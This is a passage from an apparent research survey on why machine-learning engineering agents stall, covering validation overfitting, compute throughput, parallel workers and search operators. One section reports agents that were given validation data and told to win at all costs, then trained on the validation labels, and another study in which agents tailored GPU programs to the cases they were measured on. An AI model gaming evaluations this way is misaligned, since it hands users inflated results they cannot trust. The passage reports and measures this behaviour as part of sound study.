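Blum and Hardt's Ladder is a simpler method for competitions. The leaderboard shows entrants a new score only if it beats their previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. The feedback carries little information however many entries a team submits, because a score between 0 and 1 can improve by that margin only a limited number of times. With a suitable margin, the leaderboard's worst-case error is of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n held-out examples, so it barely grows with k.

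Blum and Hardt also tried a version that sets the margin automatically, at about one standard error of the difference between two submissions. Under their attack, its error stayed close to that of picking the best of many random guesses. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition about photo quality, it ranked the teams almost exactly as Kaggle had.

They suggest that the Ladder may also explain why overfitting is often mild, because an entrant who uses the leaderboard only to check whether a new model clearly beats the old one is effectively following the same rule. AIDE's greedy search is similar, but it accepts any improvement, however small, and its summary passes earlier scores back to the backbone.

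### How much human researchers have overfitted

In 2014, Dwork and colleagues wrote that Kaggle's results frequently revealed significant overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues tested this on 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Kaggle scores every submission on a public and a private part of the test set and hides the private scores until the competition ends. Entrants can adapt only to the public part, so the difference between the two scores estimates the adaptivity gap.

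In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, most average differences were within two percentage points of zero and fell about equally on either side. Widespread overfitting would have pushed them to one side. The five competitions with larger gaps all had either very small test sets or public and private parts that were not random samples of the same data.

The researchers then looked at the top tenth of submissions in the four largest of these competitions, which had up to 35,000 submissions each. Public and private scores differed by about one point at most, and only one of the four leaned towards overfitting. But with a stricter statistical test, they found more discrepancies than chance would produce. These were most common among top submissions and least common among teams' first attempts, as would happen with mild overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least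 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting. They did not study regression competitions, such as the bike-sharing one.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for almost a decade, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Each point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet, so more accurate models lost less. Overfitting should have made later models lose the most, because their designers had tuned them against the old images for longer. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder.

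The similarity between models helps explain why reuse did so little harm. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image classifiers agree on most of their predictions, so testing a thousand of them covers far fewer possibilities than testing a thousand unrelated models would. Agents often derive new candidates from earlier ones, which probably limits overfitting in the same way. Schneider and colleagues also cite theoretical work showing that test sets with many classes are harder to overfit.

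Some individual teams are exceptions. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson in which one team tuned its parameters semi-automatically against the public leaderboard. The team led that leaderboard but finished eighth on the private one. An agent's search loop resembles that team's method more than it resembles occasional submissions by hand.

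### Reproducing an agent's results from a short prompt

Bertran and colleagues tested another explanation, that successful strategies are simple. A model that exploits quirks of thousands of validation examples has to contain information about them, and a description of a few dozen words can hold little of that information. If such a description is enough to recreate a result, the result probably doesn't depend on those quirks.

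They used eight datasets, covering census incomes, gene expression, the sentiment of film reviews, two image-classification tasks, image generation, language modelling and human preferences between chatbot answers. The language-modelling validation set had 5 million tokens (word fragments), and the others had 5,000 to 50,000 examples. Every agent was a Claude Opus model running in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. The experiment had four steps:

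1. An explorer agent repeatedly changed a training program, trained a model and received its validation score, for up to several hundred rounds. It never had access to the validation examples.
2. Each time the explorer set a new record, a compressor agent read its logs and code and described the strategy in at most 64 tokens, and separately in at most 32.
3. A fresh reproducer agent received the description and the training data and wrote its own program. It had no validation scores and was told not to search over settings.
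4. The researchers compared the reproducer's model with the explorer's on the validation data.

The reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's result at 38 of the 41 records, with either prompt length. The three failures were on the two image-classification tasks. The explorers' scores on separate held-out data stayed close to their validation scores throughout, so ordinary score-guided search caused no visible overfitting on any of the eight datasets.

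The prompts were dense lists of technical choices. One prompt for the sentiment task named a pretrained language model and gave its learning rate, batch size and a few other settings. Although the language-modelling strategy involved about 30 non-default choices, reproducers matched it with a 16-token prompt, but not with an 8-token one. With a blank prompt, they did about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the information in the prompts evidently helped.

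The 5% tolerance is too generous for some tasks. On film reviews, reproducers given a blank prompt averaged 91.1% on held-out data and one explorer finished at 94.3%, so a blank prompt would probably have passed. The gene-expression result is more convincing, because blank prompts gave 61.8% and an explorer reached 74.9%.

### One bit of feedback per attempt

In a second experiment, Bertran and colleagues replaced the explorer's scores with a single bit after each attempt, which indicated whether the new model had beaten the best so far. On all eight datasets, held-out performance was as good as with full scores or slightly better. The agents apparently gained little from knowing the size of an improvement.

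Restricting the feedback also allows a mathematical guarantee. Let |M| be the number of descriptions or feedback sequences that could occur, fixed before the search begins. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model they could lead to satisfies

|validation error − true error| ≤ √( ln(2|M|/δ) / (2n) )

where n is the number of validation examples. The possible error therefore grows with the square root of the description's length in bits and shrinks with the square root of the size of the validation set.

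For one-bit feedback, the researchers fix a maximum number of attempts T. By the time of the j-th improvement, the agent has learned only which attempts were improvements. The first attempt always counts as one, so the number of possible sequences is N_j = C(T − 1, j − 1). The bound becomes

ε_j = √( ln(2N_j/δ_j) / (2n) )

Bertran and colleagues allow 50 attempts and seven improvements, and divide a 5% chance of failure equally among the improvements, so δ_j = 0.05/7. N₁ is 1 at the first improvement, and N₇ is about 14 million at the seventh. Their example uses a validation set of size 5,000, and the other rows apply the same formula to smaller and larger sets.

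| Validation examples | Error bound at first improvement | Error bound at seventh improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7.5 points | 14.9 points |
| 5,000 | 2.4 points | 4.7 points |
| 50,000 | 0.8 points | 1.5 points |

The bound is about three times as wide with a tenth as many examples, so small competition datasets are more prone to overfitting. With 500 examples, the bound allows a model that scores 85% on validation after seven improvements to have a true accuracy of just over 70%.

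The bound is a worst case, and the observed gaps were smaller. On the five classification datasets, validation and held-out accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points. A sharper version of the formula roughly halves the bound for models with high accuracy.

The guarantee weakens quickly if the agent sees full scores. Accuracy on 5,000 examples can take 5,001 values, so each score carries about 12 bits. After 50 scores, the bound is about 21 points. With only 500 examples it is about 56 points, which is too loose to be useful. A 32-token prompt doesn't give a tight guarantee either, since the bound is about 19 points with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples. That bound also applies to the reproducer's model, not the explorer's. Bertran and colleagues point out that it overstates the risk, because compressors write in a technical shorthand that uses very few of the possible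 token sequences. The evidence that ordinary score-guided search overfits little is therefore mainly experimental.

### A search with up to 1,600 proposals

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, measured the effect over a longer series of proposals. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, revised a program that classifies forest cover, proposing up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds. The basic method kept the change with the largest gain on a fixed evaluation set. The researchers ran the experiment 30 times with 2,000 evaluation examples and 30 times with 10,000, and measured true progress on 50,000 separate examples.

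With 2,000 examples, true accuracy improved by 7.04 points, and the gain measured on the evaluation set was 0.43 points too high (standard error 0.11). With 10,000 examples, it was 0.15 points too high. These errors include selection error, so the part due to adaptation is probably smaller.

Individual steps were much less reliable than the overall result. With 2,000 examples, nearly one in five of the changes the method accepted did not improve results on the separate data. These changes did little harm to the final result because the real improvements were much larger.

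Sun and colleagues also tested a stricter method, REUSE, which shows the model only which change was accepted, if any. It requires stronger evidence as the number of possible histories grows. With K proposals per round and p acceptances so far, the number of possible histories before round t is C(t − 1, p) × K^p. At round 100, after three acceptances with eight proposals per round, that is about 80 million, or 26 bits. REUSE accepted no false improvements. With 2,000 examples, it accepted about three changes per run, compared with 13 for the basic method, and ended with a gain of 7.02 points. Applying one strict threshold to every comparison gave a gain of only 2.35 points. REUSE probably did better because it accepts weaker evidence in the early rounds, when large improvements are still available.

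The risk of overfitting to the validation set was fairly low in this setting, because the model got its detailed feedback from a separate development set of 20,000 examples and each proposal could change at most two components of the program. An agent that rewrites whole programs in response to every validation score has more opportunity to overfit.

### When agents have the validation data

When Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the agents overfit at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Validation performance typically kept rising while held-out performance stalled or fell, much as in AIRA-dojo's longest runs.

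The reproducer did not match these gains in the short-prompt test, even with 128 tokens. It fell more than 5% short of the explorer's validation result at all 38 checkpoints with severe overfitting and at 6 of the 64 without it, a false-alarm rate of about 9%.

The agents had mostly fine-tuned their models on the validation examples or added them to the training data. A reproducer without those examples was very unlikely to keep the advantage, so the result is weaker evidence about the subtler overfitting that builds up when an agent sees only validation scores. An agent that trains on the validation labels can also get an inflated score on its first attempt, before any repeated use of the validation set.

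The conditions also made overfitting unusually easy. Five of the eight tasks had smaller validation sets than in the main experiments. For CIFAR-10, the researchers cut the set from 5,000 images to 200 and made 10% of the labels wrong. On the other three tasks, they changed only the instructions and access to data. The figure of 38 in 102 is therefore not an estimate of how often ordinary agents overfit.

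Agents can also tailor solutions to the cases they are measured on without being told to. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) found that 16 of 53 gains in a search for faster GPU programs did not carry over to held-out settings, though those settings differed systematically from the measured ones.

### Kaggle-style searches that last for days

The risk of adaptive overfitting depends on how often the agent uses the validation data, so a longer running time doesn't by itself increase it. Bertran and colleagues' explorers made up to several hundred attempts, with most training runs limited to between five and ten minutes. An agent may need days to make that many attempts on a compute-heavy Kaggle task, but it could make far more on lighter tasks. With one-bit feedback, 1,000 attempts and 20 improvements, the bound at the last improvement is about 10 points for 5,000 validation examples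 and 31 for 500.

Many competitions also have less validation data than the experiments that found little overfitting. The bike-sharing competition has about 10,900 labelled hours, so a 10% validation split would contain about 1,100. Neighbouring hours resemble each other, so the effective sample size is even smaller. Roelofs and colleagues treated one competition as an outlier partly because its roughly 4,000 test examples came from only seven people. Five-fold cross-validation reduces the problem by scoring every labelled example.

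The most important difference is probably that AIRA-dojo's candidate programs had access to the validation labels. A program can overfit without training on those labels directly. Dwork and colleagues list choosing features, tuning settings and deciding when to stop training as common ways of reusing held-out data. A program can try 200 settings on the same validation folds and print only the best score, which the harness records as one candidate. The number of candidates can therefore be far lower than the number of times a run has used its validation data.

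The experiments suggest a gap of two points or less for agents that see only scores from several thousand examples. That could still make an agent miss a medal where many teams have nearly equal scores, but adaptive overfitting is unlikely to cause large failures for these agents. Much larger gaps are plausible for agents that have the labels of a small validation set, and could account for part of AIRA-dojo's declines.

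A direct test would need a competition with plenty of labelled data. One group of agents would be scored on the same 1,000 hidden examples every time, and another on a new sample of 1,000 each time. Both groups would choose their final submission using the same third set. The scores would be about equally noisy, but only the first group could overfit through reuse, so a growing difference in test performance would show how much harm reuse does.

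## Hardware limits, software faults and parallel workers

A run can also level off because it completes too few experiments. An agent that tests only a handful of candidates a day has few chances to find a better one, even if its ideas are good and its validation scores are accurate. Hambardzumyan and colleagues designed AIRA2 partly in response to this problem. They estimate that an agent tests 1 to 20 candidates a day on compute-heavy tasks, where one training run can last for hours.

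### How many experiments fit into a day

Suppose a successful experiment takes T hours, a share p of all experiments succeed, and each failure wastes F hours. The agent has on average (1 − p)/p failures for every success, so W workers produce about

K = 24W / (T + F(1 − p)/p)

useful candidates a day.

| Length of a successful experiment | Failures | Candidates a day, one worker | Candidates a day, eight workers |
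|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | None | 96 | 768 |
| 4 hours | None | 6 | 48 |
| 4 hours | Half crash after 10 minutes | 5.8 | 46 |
| 4 hours | Half crash at the very end | 3 | 24 |

Crashes late in a run can halve the number of useful trials, because a program that trains for four hours and then fails while writing its predictions uses as much compute as a successful one. Early crashes waste almost no compute.

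With so few trials, a flat stretch is weak evidence that the agent has run out of ideas. If each new candidate has a one-in-five chance of improving on the best so far, an agent with four-hour experiments will go 12 hours, or three experiments, without progress about half the time. With 15-minute experiments, the same agent would almost never go that long without progress. Plotting scores against the number of completed candidates, as well as against hours, would help to distinguish an agent that has run out of ideas from one that has completed few experiments.

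Extra throughput helps most when trials are scarce. In the normal model used earlier for selection error, an eightfold increase from 6 candidates to 48 raises the expected quality of the submission from 0.90 to 1.58, while an eightfold increase from 500 to 4,000 adds only about 0.4. A shortage of trials is therefore a plausible cause of plateaus on heavy tasks, but an unlikely one on light tasks, where an agent may test hundreds of candidates in a day. It also can't explain a reversal, because a reversal is a failure of selection.

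### Crashes, queues and idle processors

*MLE Agents* reports failures in unusual detail for an industrial system that improves recommendation models. Each experiment trained a model on 64 GPUs. Over 31 days, 1,252 runs finished, and another 2,798 attempts failed or had to be retried, mostly because of temporary infrastructure errors. These failures made up 69% of attempts but only 11% of job-hours (about 600 of roughly 5,600), because the average failed attempt lasted about 13 minutes and the average completed run about four hours.

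Faster training probably mattered more. Early experiments took 6 to 10 hours each. After the engineers sped up training, partly by reporting metrics less often, the median fell to 3.5 hours, including queue time. At that speed, the same hardware can run roughly twice as many experiments per day.

GPUs can also sit idle while agents wait for them. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a system in which more than a thousand agent sessions write fast GPU programs. An agent had to lock a GPU for exclusive use before testing a program. Early in the run, agents held every lock and about five requests were waiting for each GPU, yet the GPUs were busy only about 13% of the time. Agents kept their locks while a CPU compiled their programs and while a command shell started, which took 12 to 15 seconds.

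The engineers moved compilation outside the lock, cut the shell's start-up time to milliseconds and made some measurements optional. The number of candidates tested per hour rose by a factor of 3.6 on the same GPUs, and the lock time per successful candidate fell by 71%. A 71% fall would by itself allow about 3.4 times as many candidates, so the locks were probably the main limit, and more agents would only have lengthened the queue. However, the restart included several changes, and the engineers did not test this directly by varying the number of agents.

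Better hardware doesn't help if the agent isn't producing anything to run. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked single agents to speed up a program for a simulated processor. Of 763 completed turns, 532 produced no candidate, and these turns accounted for two-thirds of the money spent on the language model.

Agents can also use less compute per experiment. *ArchPilot* (2025) describes an agent that screens candidates with short proxy training runs, combines the results into a score weighted by each proxy's reliability, and fully trains only the most promising designs. The agent outperformed AIDE on MLE-bench. But shorter runs usually give noisier estimates of final quality. In the normal model, testing 100 candidates with twice the usual validation error gives an expected quality of 1.12, barely above the 1.09 from testing 10 candidates with the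 usual error. A proxy that uses a tenth of the compute of a full run therefore brings little benefit if it doubles the error.

### What a better environment was worth

In OpenAI's tests, AIDE with o1-preview won medals in 35.2% of its runs on MLE-bench Lite. Toledo and colleagues ran their own version of AIDE in AIRA-dojo, with the same model and 24-hour limit, and it won medals in 45.9%. This 10.7-point gain is larger than either of the gains with DeepSeek R1, where AIRA-dojo's improved operators added 5.7 points to greedy search and then switching to tree search added another 2.2.

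The rerun gave AIDE an H200 GPU instead of an A10, a standard software image with the usual machine-learning packages, a four-hour limit on each program instead of a nine-hour one, and newly written agent code. It also had fewer processor cores and less RAM, so those can't explain the gain. Adding a second A10 had no clear benefit in MLE-bench's hardware test, but the H200's larger memory can hold models that would not fit on an A10. The experiment shows that the environment as a whole matters a good deal, but not which part of it made the difference.

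The medal rate on the same tasks rose from 47.7% to 55.0% in a later rerun. Toledo and colleagues had made the file system faster and stored copies of commonly used pretrained models, because programs had been failing when they exceeded the download limits. They had also set the backbone to a high reasoning effort. The comparison may also mix agents, since 47.7% is the figure for tree search with DeepSeek R1 and 55.0% is for greedy search with o3. The 7.3-point gain is therefore an upper estimate of the infrastructure fixes' effect, and the real effect could be much smaller.

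Toledo and colleagues list the main faults they met in an appendix on infrastructure:

- Outside language-model services slowed down as the number of agents grew, and their rate limits capped how many agents could run in parallel. The team hosted DeepSeek R1 on its own servers and ran fewer agents at once with o3.
- Agents damaged their own software by installing incompatible packages. The team put each agent in a container, an isolated copy of the software environment that starts clean every time.
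- Machines failed during long runs. The team added checkpoints, which save a run's state so that it can resume.

In their example, 1,000 agents each run for 24 hours, or 24,000 hours in total. A machine in a large research cluster fails about once every 1,000 hours, so about 24 failures are likely. If each agent has its own machine, a failure would affect about 2.4% of one-day runs, 7% of three-day runs and 11% of five-day runs. Without checkpoints, researchers would lose a larger share of long runs than short ones, and could mistake the losses for a decline in the agent's performance.

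Many software faults are more mundane. AIRA-dojo's prompts include warnings to the backbone model about an outdated argument in a popular decision-tree library and about model names that an image library no longer accepts. When a program crashes, the harness limits repairs to ten attempts or 12 hours, whichever comes first, so a single bug can still use up half of a 24-hour run.

### Why more hardware may do nothing

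Toledo and colleagues set four conditions for extra compute to help, and better infrastructure meets only one of them. The others concern the validation scores, the operators and the search policy. If an agent has ten GPUs instead of one, a harness that runs one program at a time leaves nine idle, unless the backbone writes programs that train on several GPUs. Using all ten still helps little if the operators can't produce better candidates.

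Removing one obstacle may therefore have no effect until the team also removes another. For example, replacing AIDE's greedy search with tree search or evolutionary search made almost no difference when the agent kept AIDE's original operators.

### Workers that don't wait for each other

In a synchronous system, parallel workers start a batch of experiments together and wait for the slowest to finish before starting the next batch. If seven experiments take one hour and an eighth takes four, the batch produces eight candidates in four hours, and seven workers are idle for three of those hours. Asynchronous workers start a new experiment as soon as they finish the last one, so they would produce 29 candidates in the same four hours if the additional experiments also took an hour each.

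*Frontis-MA1* (2026) reports step times for training a language model to do machine-learning engineering, where each training step requires running many of the model's programs. A step averaged 97.0 minutes when the system waited for every program to finish, and 50.8 minutes when it did not. Asynchronous systems, which don't wait, can favour quick tasks and programs that crash immediately, but the tasks stayed well balanced in this case.

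AIRA2's workers search asynchronously too, although a worker starting a new experiment can't take account of those still running. Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that eight GPUs complete about eight times as many experiments as one.

### Results with one, four and eight GPUs

To measure how much this throughput helped, Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran AIRA2 with different numbers of workers on the 30-task subset of MLE-bench. They also ran a best-of-K version with eight workers that shared nothing and started every solution from scratch, with no memory of earlier attempts. The table gives average percentile ranks, with standard errors of 3.4 to 3.9 points.

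| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GPUs, shared population | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 4 GPUs, shared population | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 1 GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 8 GPUs, nothing shared | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

After 3 hours of wall-clock time, the agent scored 18.6 points higher with eight GPUs than with one. The gap was 15.0 points after 24 hours and 12.5 after 72. The one-GPU agent was still gaining about four points per doubling of time at the end, so it had not reached a plateau. This supports the throughput argument, since the same agent scored much higher on the same tasks when it could run more experiments.

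Doubling AIRA2's GPUs from four to eight helped a little in the first three hours and made no measurable difference after that. One reason may be that the workers share a population and selection is close to greedy, so eight workers probably spend much of their time revising the same few parents. Scores on seven of the 30 tasks were also above the 99th percentile by the end, which left little room for improvement on those tasks.

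Comparing the versions at equal GPU-hours is a fairer test of efficiency. With 24 GPU-hours, eight GPUs score 59.9 after three hours and one GPU scores 56.8 after a day, a difference of 3.1 points. Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that the gap grows to 5.2 points at 96 GPU-hours and 7.5 at 144. They suggest that several workers explore more varied designs, while a single worker gets stuck improving one.

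The growth of the gap between the eight-GPU and one-GPU agents is less certain than the gap itself. One GPU needs 144 hours to use 144 GPU-hours, but the standard runs lasted 72 hours. The eight-GPU task results average 68.8 after 12 hours, or 96 GPU-hours. A gap of 5.2 points puts the one-GPU agent at 63.6, almost exactly its score at 72 hours. Either the one-GPU agent stopped improving at 72 hours, after gaining 6.7 points over the previous two days, or the comparison carries its last score forward. If the score was carried forward, some of the widening comes from comparing a run that was still going with one that had ended.

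Four GPUs appear to be a better use of the hardware than eight, whose main advantage is speed. With 96 GPU-hours, four GPUs running for a day score 71.2, compared with 68.8 for eight GPUs running for half a day.

### How other agents compare on equal hardware

Most of the other agents in AIRA2's main comparison used one GPU, though MARS+ and ML-Master 2.0 used two. AIRA2's lead over these agents depends on its extra hardware. After 24 hours with one GPU, it scored 56.8, while MLEvolve scored 64.1 and FM-Agent 2.0 scored 69.6, also with one GPU and the same Gemini 3.0 backbone. AIRA2 held back a fifth of the labelled data for its scoring protocol, which may account for part of the difference. Hambardzumyan and colleagues acknowledge that they designed AIRA2 for plentiful compute and that it may not be the best choice for a single GPU.

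With the newer Gemini 3.1, AIRA2 reached 71.7 after three hours on eight GPUs. CobraAgent, which used a mixture of Gemini models, reached 72.7 after 24 hours on one GPU. Both used 24 GPU-hours, so they were about equally efficient, but AIRA2 needed an eighth of the time. The speed would help a user with a deadline, but it does not mean that AIRA2 finds better solutions for the same amount of compute.

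### Sharing between workers

The eight workers that shared nothing scored 64.0 after one day and gained only 1.2 points over the next two, while the workers with a shared population gained 4.2. The independent workers finished about level with the one-GPU agent, which had used an eighth as many GPU-hours. Scoring was fixed and outside the agents' control in both versions, so the inconsistent evaluation that affected earlier agents can't explain why the independent workers levelled off.

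A more likely explanation is that the best of many fresh attempts improves slowly because each attempt has to rediscover everything. A worker with access to the population can start from a strong solution, and its typical candidate improves as the run goes on.

However, workers without a shared population also lost access to their own earlier solutions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of sharing between workers. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that parallel workers need shared state, but a fairer test would run eight separate one-GPU searches, each building on its own population, and choose the best result at the end. If that result was also near 65, sharing between workers would be what matters, but a result close to 76 would mean it is enough for each worker to build on its own solutions.

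Brilliantov and colleagues found a smaller effect with a capable coding agent on one GPU. Over 24 hours, they compared independent attempts of up to six hours each with searches in which every attempt built on an earlier one. The independent attempts started strongly and then slowed, as they did in AIRA2. But the best search that built on earlier attempts finished only 2.7 percentile points ahead (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 6.6). When few attempts fit in a day, each has less earlier work to build on.

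Sharing between parallel agents can go too far, but it often helps. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* compares several ways of using 100 agents that each work for 12 hours. The tasks include machine learning, GPU programming and formal proofs, and the main model is Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model. Agents in a team can post notes to a common forum, and nobody assigns the work. On a graph node classification task, a team of ten scored 79.0 on average, while the best of ten independent agents scored 69.1. Eight of the 12 tasks showed the same pattern.

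Adding agents to a team did not keep raising its score. On the four tasks tested with very large teams, the score fell as the team grew from 64 agents to 100, and ten separate teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30%. These results come from only one to five runs per team size. Agents tend to copy each other's successes. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying spreads good ideas quickly, but it may also lead a large team to settle on one approach too early.

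How agents share work also matters. When the researchers replaced the forum with a manager that assigned tasks and collected reports, teams did worse than independent agents on all three tasks tested, partly because workers had to wait for the manager. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), where four agents worked on speeding up GPU programs, sharing experience sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. When the agents also had specialised roles, their programs were faster than those of independent agents in all seven comparisons, by 1.9% to 27.5%. The study did not match compute across these versions.

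*AutoScientists* (2026) recommends running just enough agents to keep the available hardware busy. It projects that nine agents would finish the same work 3.25 times as fast as two, with similar quality. This speedup is smaller than the 4.5-fold increase in agents, so each agent would contribute less in the larger group.

### One long attempt or several short ones

Someone with a fixed number of hours on one GPU can use them all for one attempt or divide them among several. Dividing them worked well in an early case, RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning research tasks that the research organisation METR released in 2024. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, METR's Joel Becker recalls that the team expected agents of the time, such as those based on o1-preview, to soon stop improving. The score from a single attempt did typically level off, even when plotted against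 time on a logarithmic scale. But the best score kept rising as the team added attempts, and an apparent plateau between 12 and 20 attempts disappeared when they collected more data.

Becker argues that a plateau in a single attempt understates what an agent can do, because a simple harness could run several short attempts in sequence and keep the best. The combined run would keep improving where one long attempt had stalled. This works on RE-Bench because agents can usually see their real score as they work.

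An invented example shows how much that condition matters. Suppose an agent has 32 hours. Its average score is 0.40 for a two-hour attempt, 0.50 for an eight-hour attempt and 0.55 for a 32-hour attempt. Scores vary between attempts with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the agent submits the attempt that looks best.

| Division of 32 hours | Agent sees true scores | Agent sees noisy scores | Agent picks at random |
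|---|---|---|---|
| One 32-hour attempt | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Four 8-hour attempts | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Sixteen 2-hour attempts | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.40 |

In the middle column, the error in the observed scores is as large as the real differences between attempts. Dividing the time still helps, but four longer attempts now do better than sixteen short ones. If the scores are useless, dividing the time makes the result worse. MLE-bench agents have only validation scores to judge attempts by, so many short attempts should help them less than they help agents on RE-Bench.

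The best division also depends on how much an agent gains from working longer. On the graph task, Qwen3.8-27B's average score rose only from 52.0 after six hours to 52.7 after 12. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* estimates that the longer session would have needed to gain about 3.4 points to justify the extra time, so two six-hour attempts were the better choice. On EdgeBench, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.8 did clearly better with one 12-hour run than with six two-hour attempts. RE-Bench's early result may therefore apply less to strong models that can build on hours of their own work, though the two later experiments also used different tasks.

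Several independent agents don't always do better than one with the same total budget. Tan and colleagues compared one agent with a group of four, giving each setup the same total budget for the language model. On three optimisation tasks, the group's average results were 10% to 21% better. On the only task that involved training a model, improving a small language model within five minutes of training, the average results were identical. They ran each setup only three times per task.

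A stalled agent can also restart from its best solution. Tan and colleagues took agents that had stalled on a programming-contest problem and gave each 30 more proposals. Some continued with their full history, while others began a new session with only the best solution. A single agent gained 1.6% for $6.66 by continuing and 4.5% for $3.44 by restarting. Four parallel agents gained 1.9% by continuing and 7.0% by restarting. Results varied considerably between the three repetitions. Restarting cost about half as much because the backbone no longer had to process a long history at every step.

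## The quality of what the agent proposes

An agent with accurate scores and plenty of processors still stalls if its new programs are no better than its old ones. The backbone may no longer propose useful changes, or it may propose good ones but fail to turn them into working code. Researchers have looked for these problems by changing one part of an agent at a time: the operators that write new candidates, the policy that picks which candidate to develop, the tools the backbone can use, or the backbone.

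Progress can slow sharply even if the agent's ideas never get worse. Suppose all its candidates come from the same pool, so the hundredth is as good on average as the first. Candidate number K then has a 1/K chance of being the best so far, because each of the first K is equally likely to be the best. The agent can expect about three record-breaking candidates among its first ten, but only 0.7 among the next ten and 0.7 among candidates 101 to 200. A graph of its best score so far would rise fast, then stay nearly flat with occasional jumps. An agent improves steadily only if it learns from earlier candidates, so that its new candidates get better on average.

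### Operators and search policies in AIRA-dojo

Toledo and colleagues first kept AIDE's operators and changed only the search policy. They tried tree search with the exploration constant c set to 0, 0.25 and 0.75, and evolutionary search. Medal rates on MLE-bench Lite barely differed. If AIDE had stalled because it kept working on one branch, its results should have improved as c rose. Removing AIDE's memory step made almost no difference either.

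The team concluded that the operators were limiting the search, and wrote new ones with three changes. First, the prompt asks for a simple program when the parent candidate has few offspring and an advanced one when it has five or more. Second, when drafting or improving, the backbone receives only summaries of other candidates made from the same parent, which encourages it to try something different. When debugging, it receives the whole chain of earlier repairs, so it is less likely to undo a fix and then redo it. Third, the prompts tell reasoning models to think at length before they answer. The new operators generate about twice as much text per run.

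With DeepSeek R1 and greedy search, the new operators raised the medal rate from 39.8% to 45.5%. Switching from greedy to tree search then raised it to 47.7%. If these rates have a standard error of about 1.5 points, as the team's greedy agent had with o3, the difference between two agents has a standard error of about 2.1 points. The 5.7-point gain from the operators is well outside that error, but the 2.2-point gain from tree search is about the same size as it. With o3, greedy and tree search won medals about equally often, although tree search won slightly more golds.

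Toledo and colleagues did not test the three changes separately, so the whole gain could come from longer reasoning. But the operators seem to have affected more than speed. In runs lasting several days, AIDE stayed on its plateau while the greedy agent with the new operators kept improving for many hours. Both used the same search policy and hardware, so AIDE's plateau must have come at least partly from its operators.

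The finding about search policies is less secure because, as Hambardzumyan and colleagues point out, evaluation noise confounds it. A tree search has to compare branches, but in AIRA-dojo each candidate computed its own score, so the scores can't be compared reliably. A sophisticated policy may therefore do no better than a simple one, even if it would do better with reliable scores.

### Operators that can run code

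AIRA-dojo's operators produce a whole program in one response, whereas AIRA2's workers can run and debug code before they submit it. Hambardzumyan and colleagues measured the effect of this difference by running a version of AIRA2 with single-response operators that was otherwise unchanged. The table gives average percentile ranks.

| Operators | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
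| Single-response | 54.4 | 68.6 | 73.7 |
| Difference | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.3 |

Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so none of these differences is clearly outside the noise. Still, their pattern looks like a difference in speed. By interpolation between the published scores on a logarithmic time axis, the single-response version needed nearly seven hours to reach the score that the multi-step version reached in three. The multi-step version needed about 14 hours to reach the single-response version's 24-hour score and about 40 hours to reach its 72-hour score. Multi-step operators therefore made the search roughly twice as fast throughout. The gap in scores narrows because doubling the search time adds fewer points once the curve has begun to flatten.

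Single-response operators can catch up because the evolutionary loop passes printed output and error messages to the next response. The backbone gets much the same information, but more slowly. Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect a larger benefit on tasks that need other tools, such as a web browser, but they did not test this.

Replacing the backbone model, Gemini 3.0, with Gemini 3.1 had a larger effect, adding 11.8 points at three hours, 9.7 at 24 hours and 7.1 at 72 hours. In three hours, the newer model matched the older one's 24-hour score, and its own 24-hour score was higher than any score the older one achieved in 72 hours.

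Sometimes a single good idea greatly improves an agent's result on a task. In a competition on restoring a word deleted from a sentence, an AIRA2 run reached the top of the leaderboard by training one language model to find where the word was missing and another to fill the gap. It trained the first on eight million sentences from which it had deleted words. The earlier greedy agent with o3 had won a medal on this task in only one of 20 runs.

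### Chat replies and coding sessions

Brilliantov and colleagues asked in October 2026 which parts of an elaborate harness still help a strong backbone model. Much of the usual harness design, such as separate steps for drafting and debugging, dates from when the backbone could only return text. They rebuilt the common components in a single codebase and tested them on 29 of the 30 tasks used for AIRA2. Every agent had one A100 GPU, 12 CPU cores and 144 GB of memory, and the backbone was GLM 5.2 unless stated otherwise.

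The first comparison was between two ways of producing a single solution within six hours. In the chat version, the backbone model receives the task description and a summary of the data, and replies with a complete program. If the program fails, the harness returns the error and prompts for a corrected version, repeating until one produces a valid submission. In the coding version, the backbone works in a folder with the data, where it can inspect files, run small tests and debug before one full training run.

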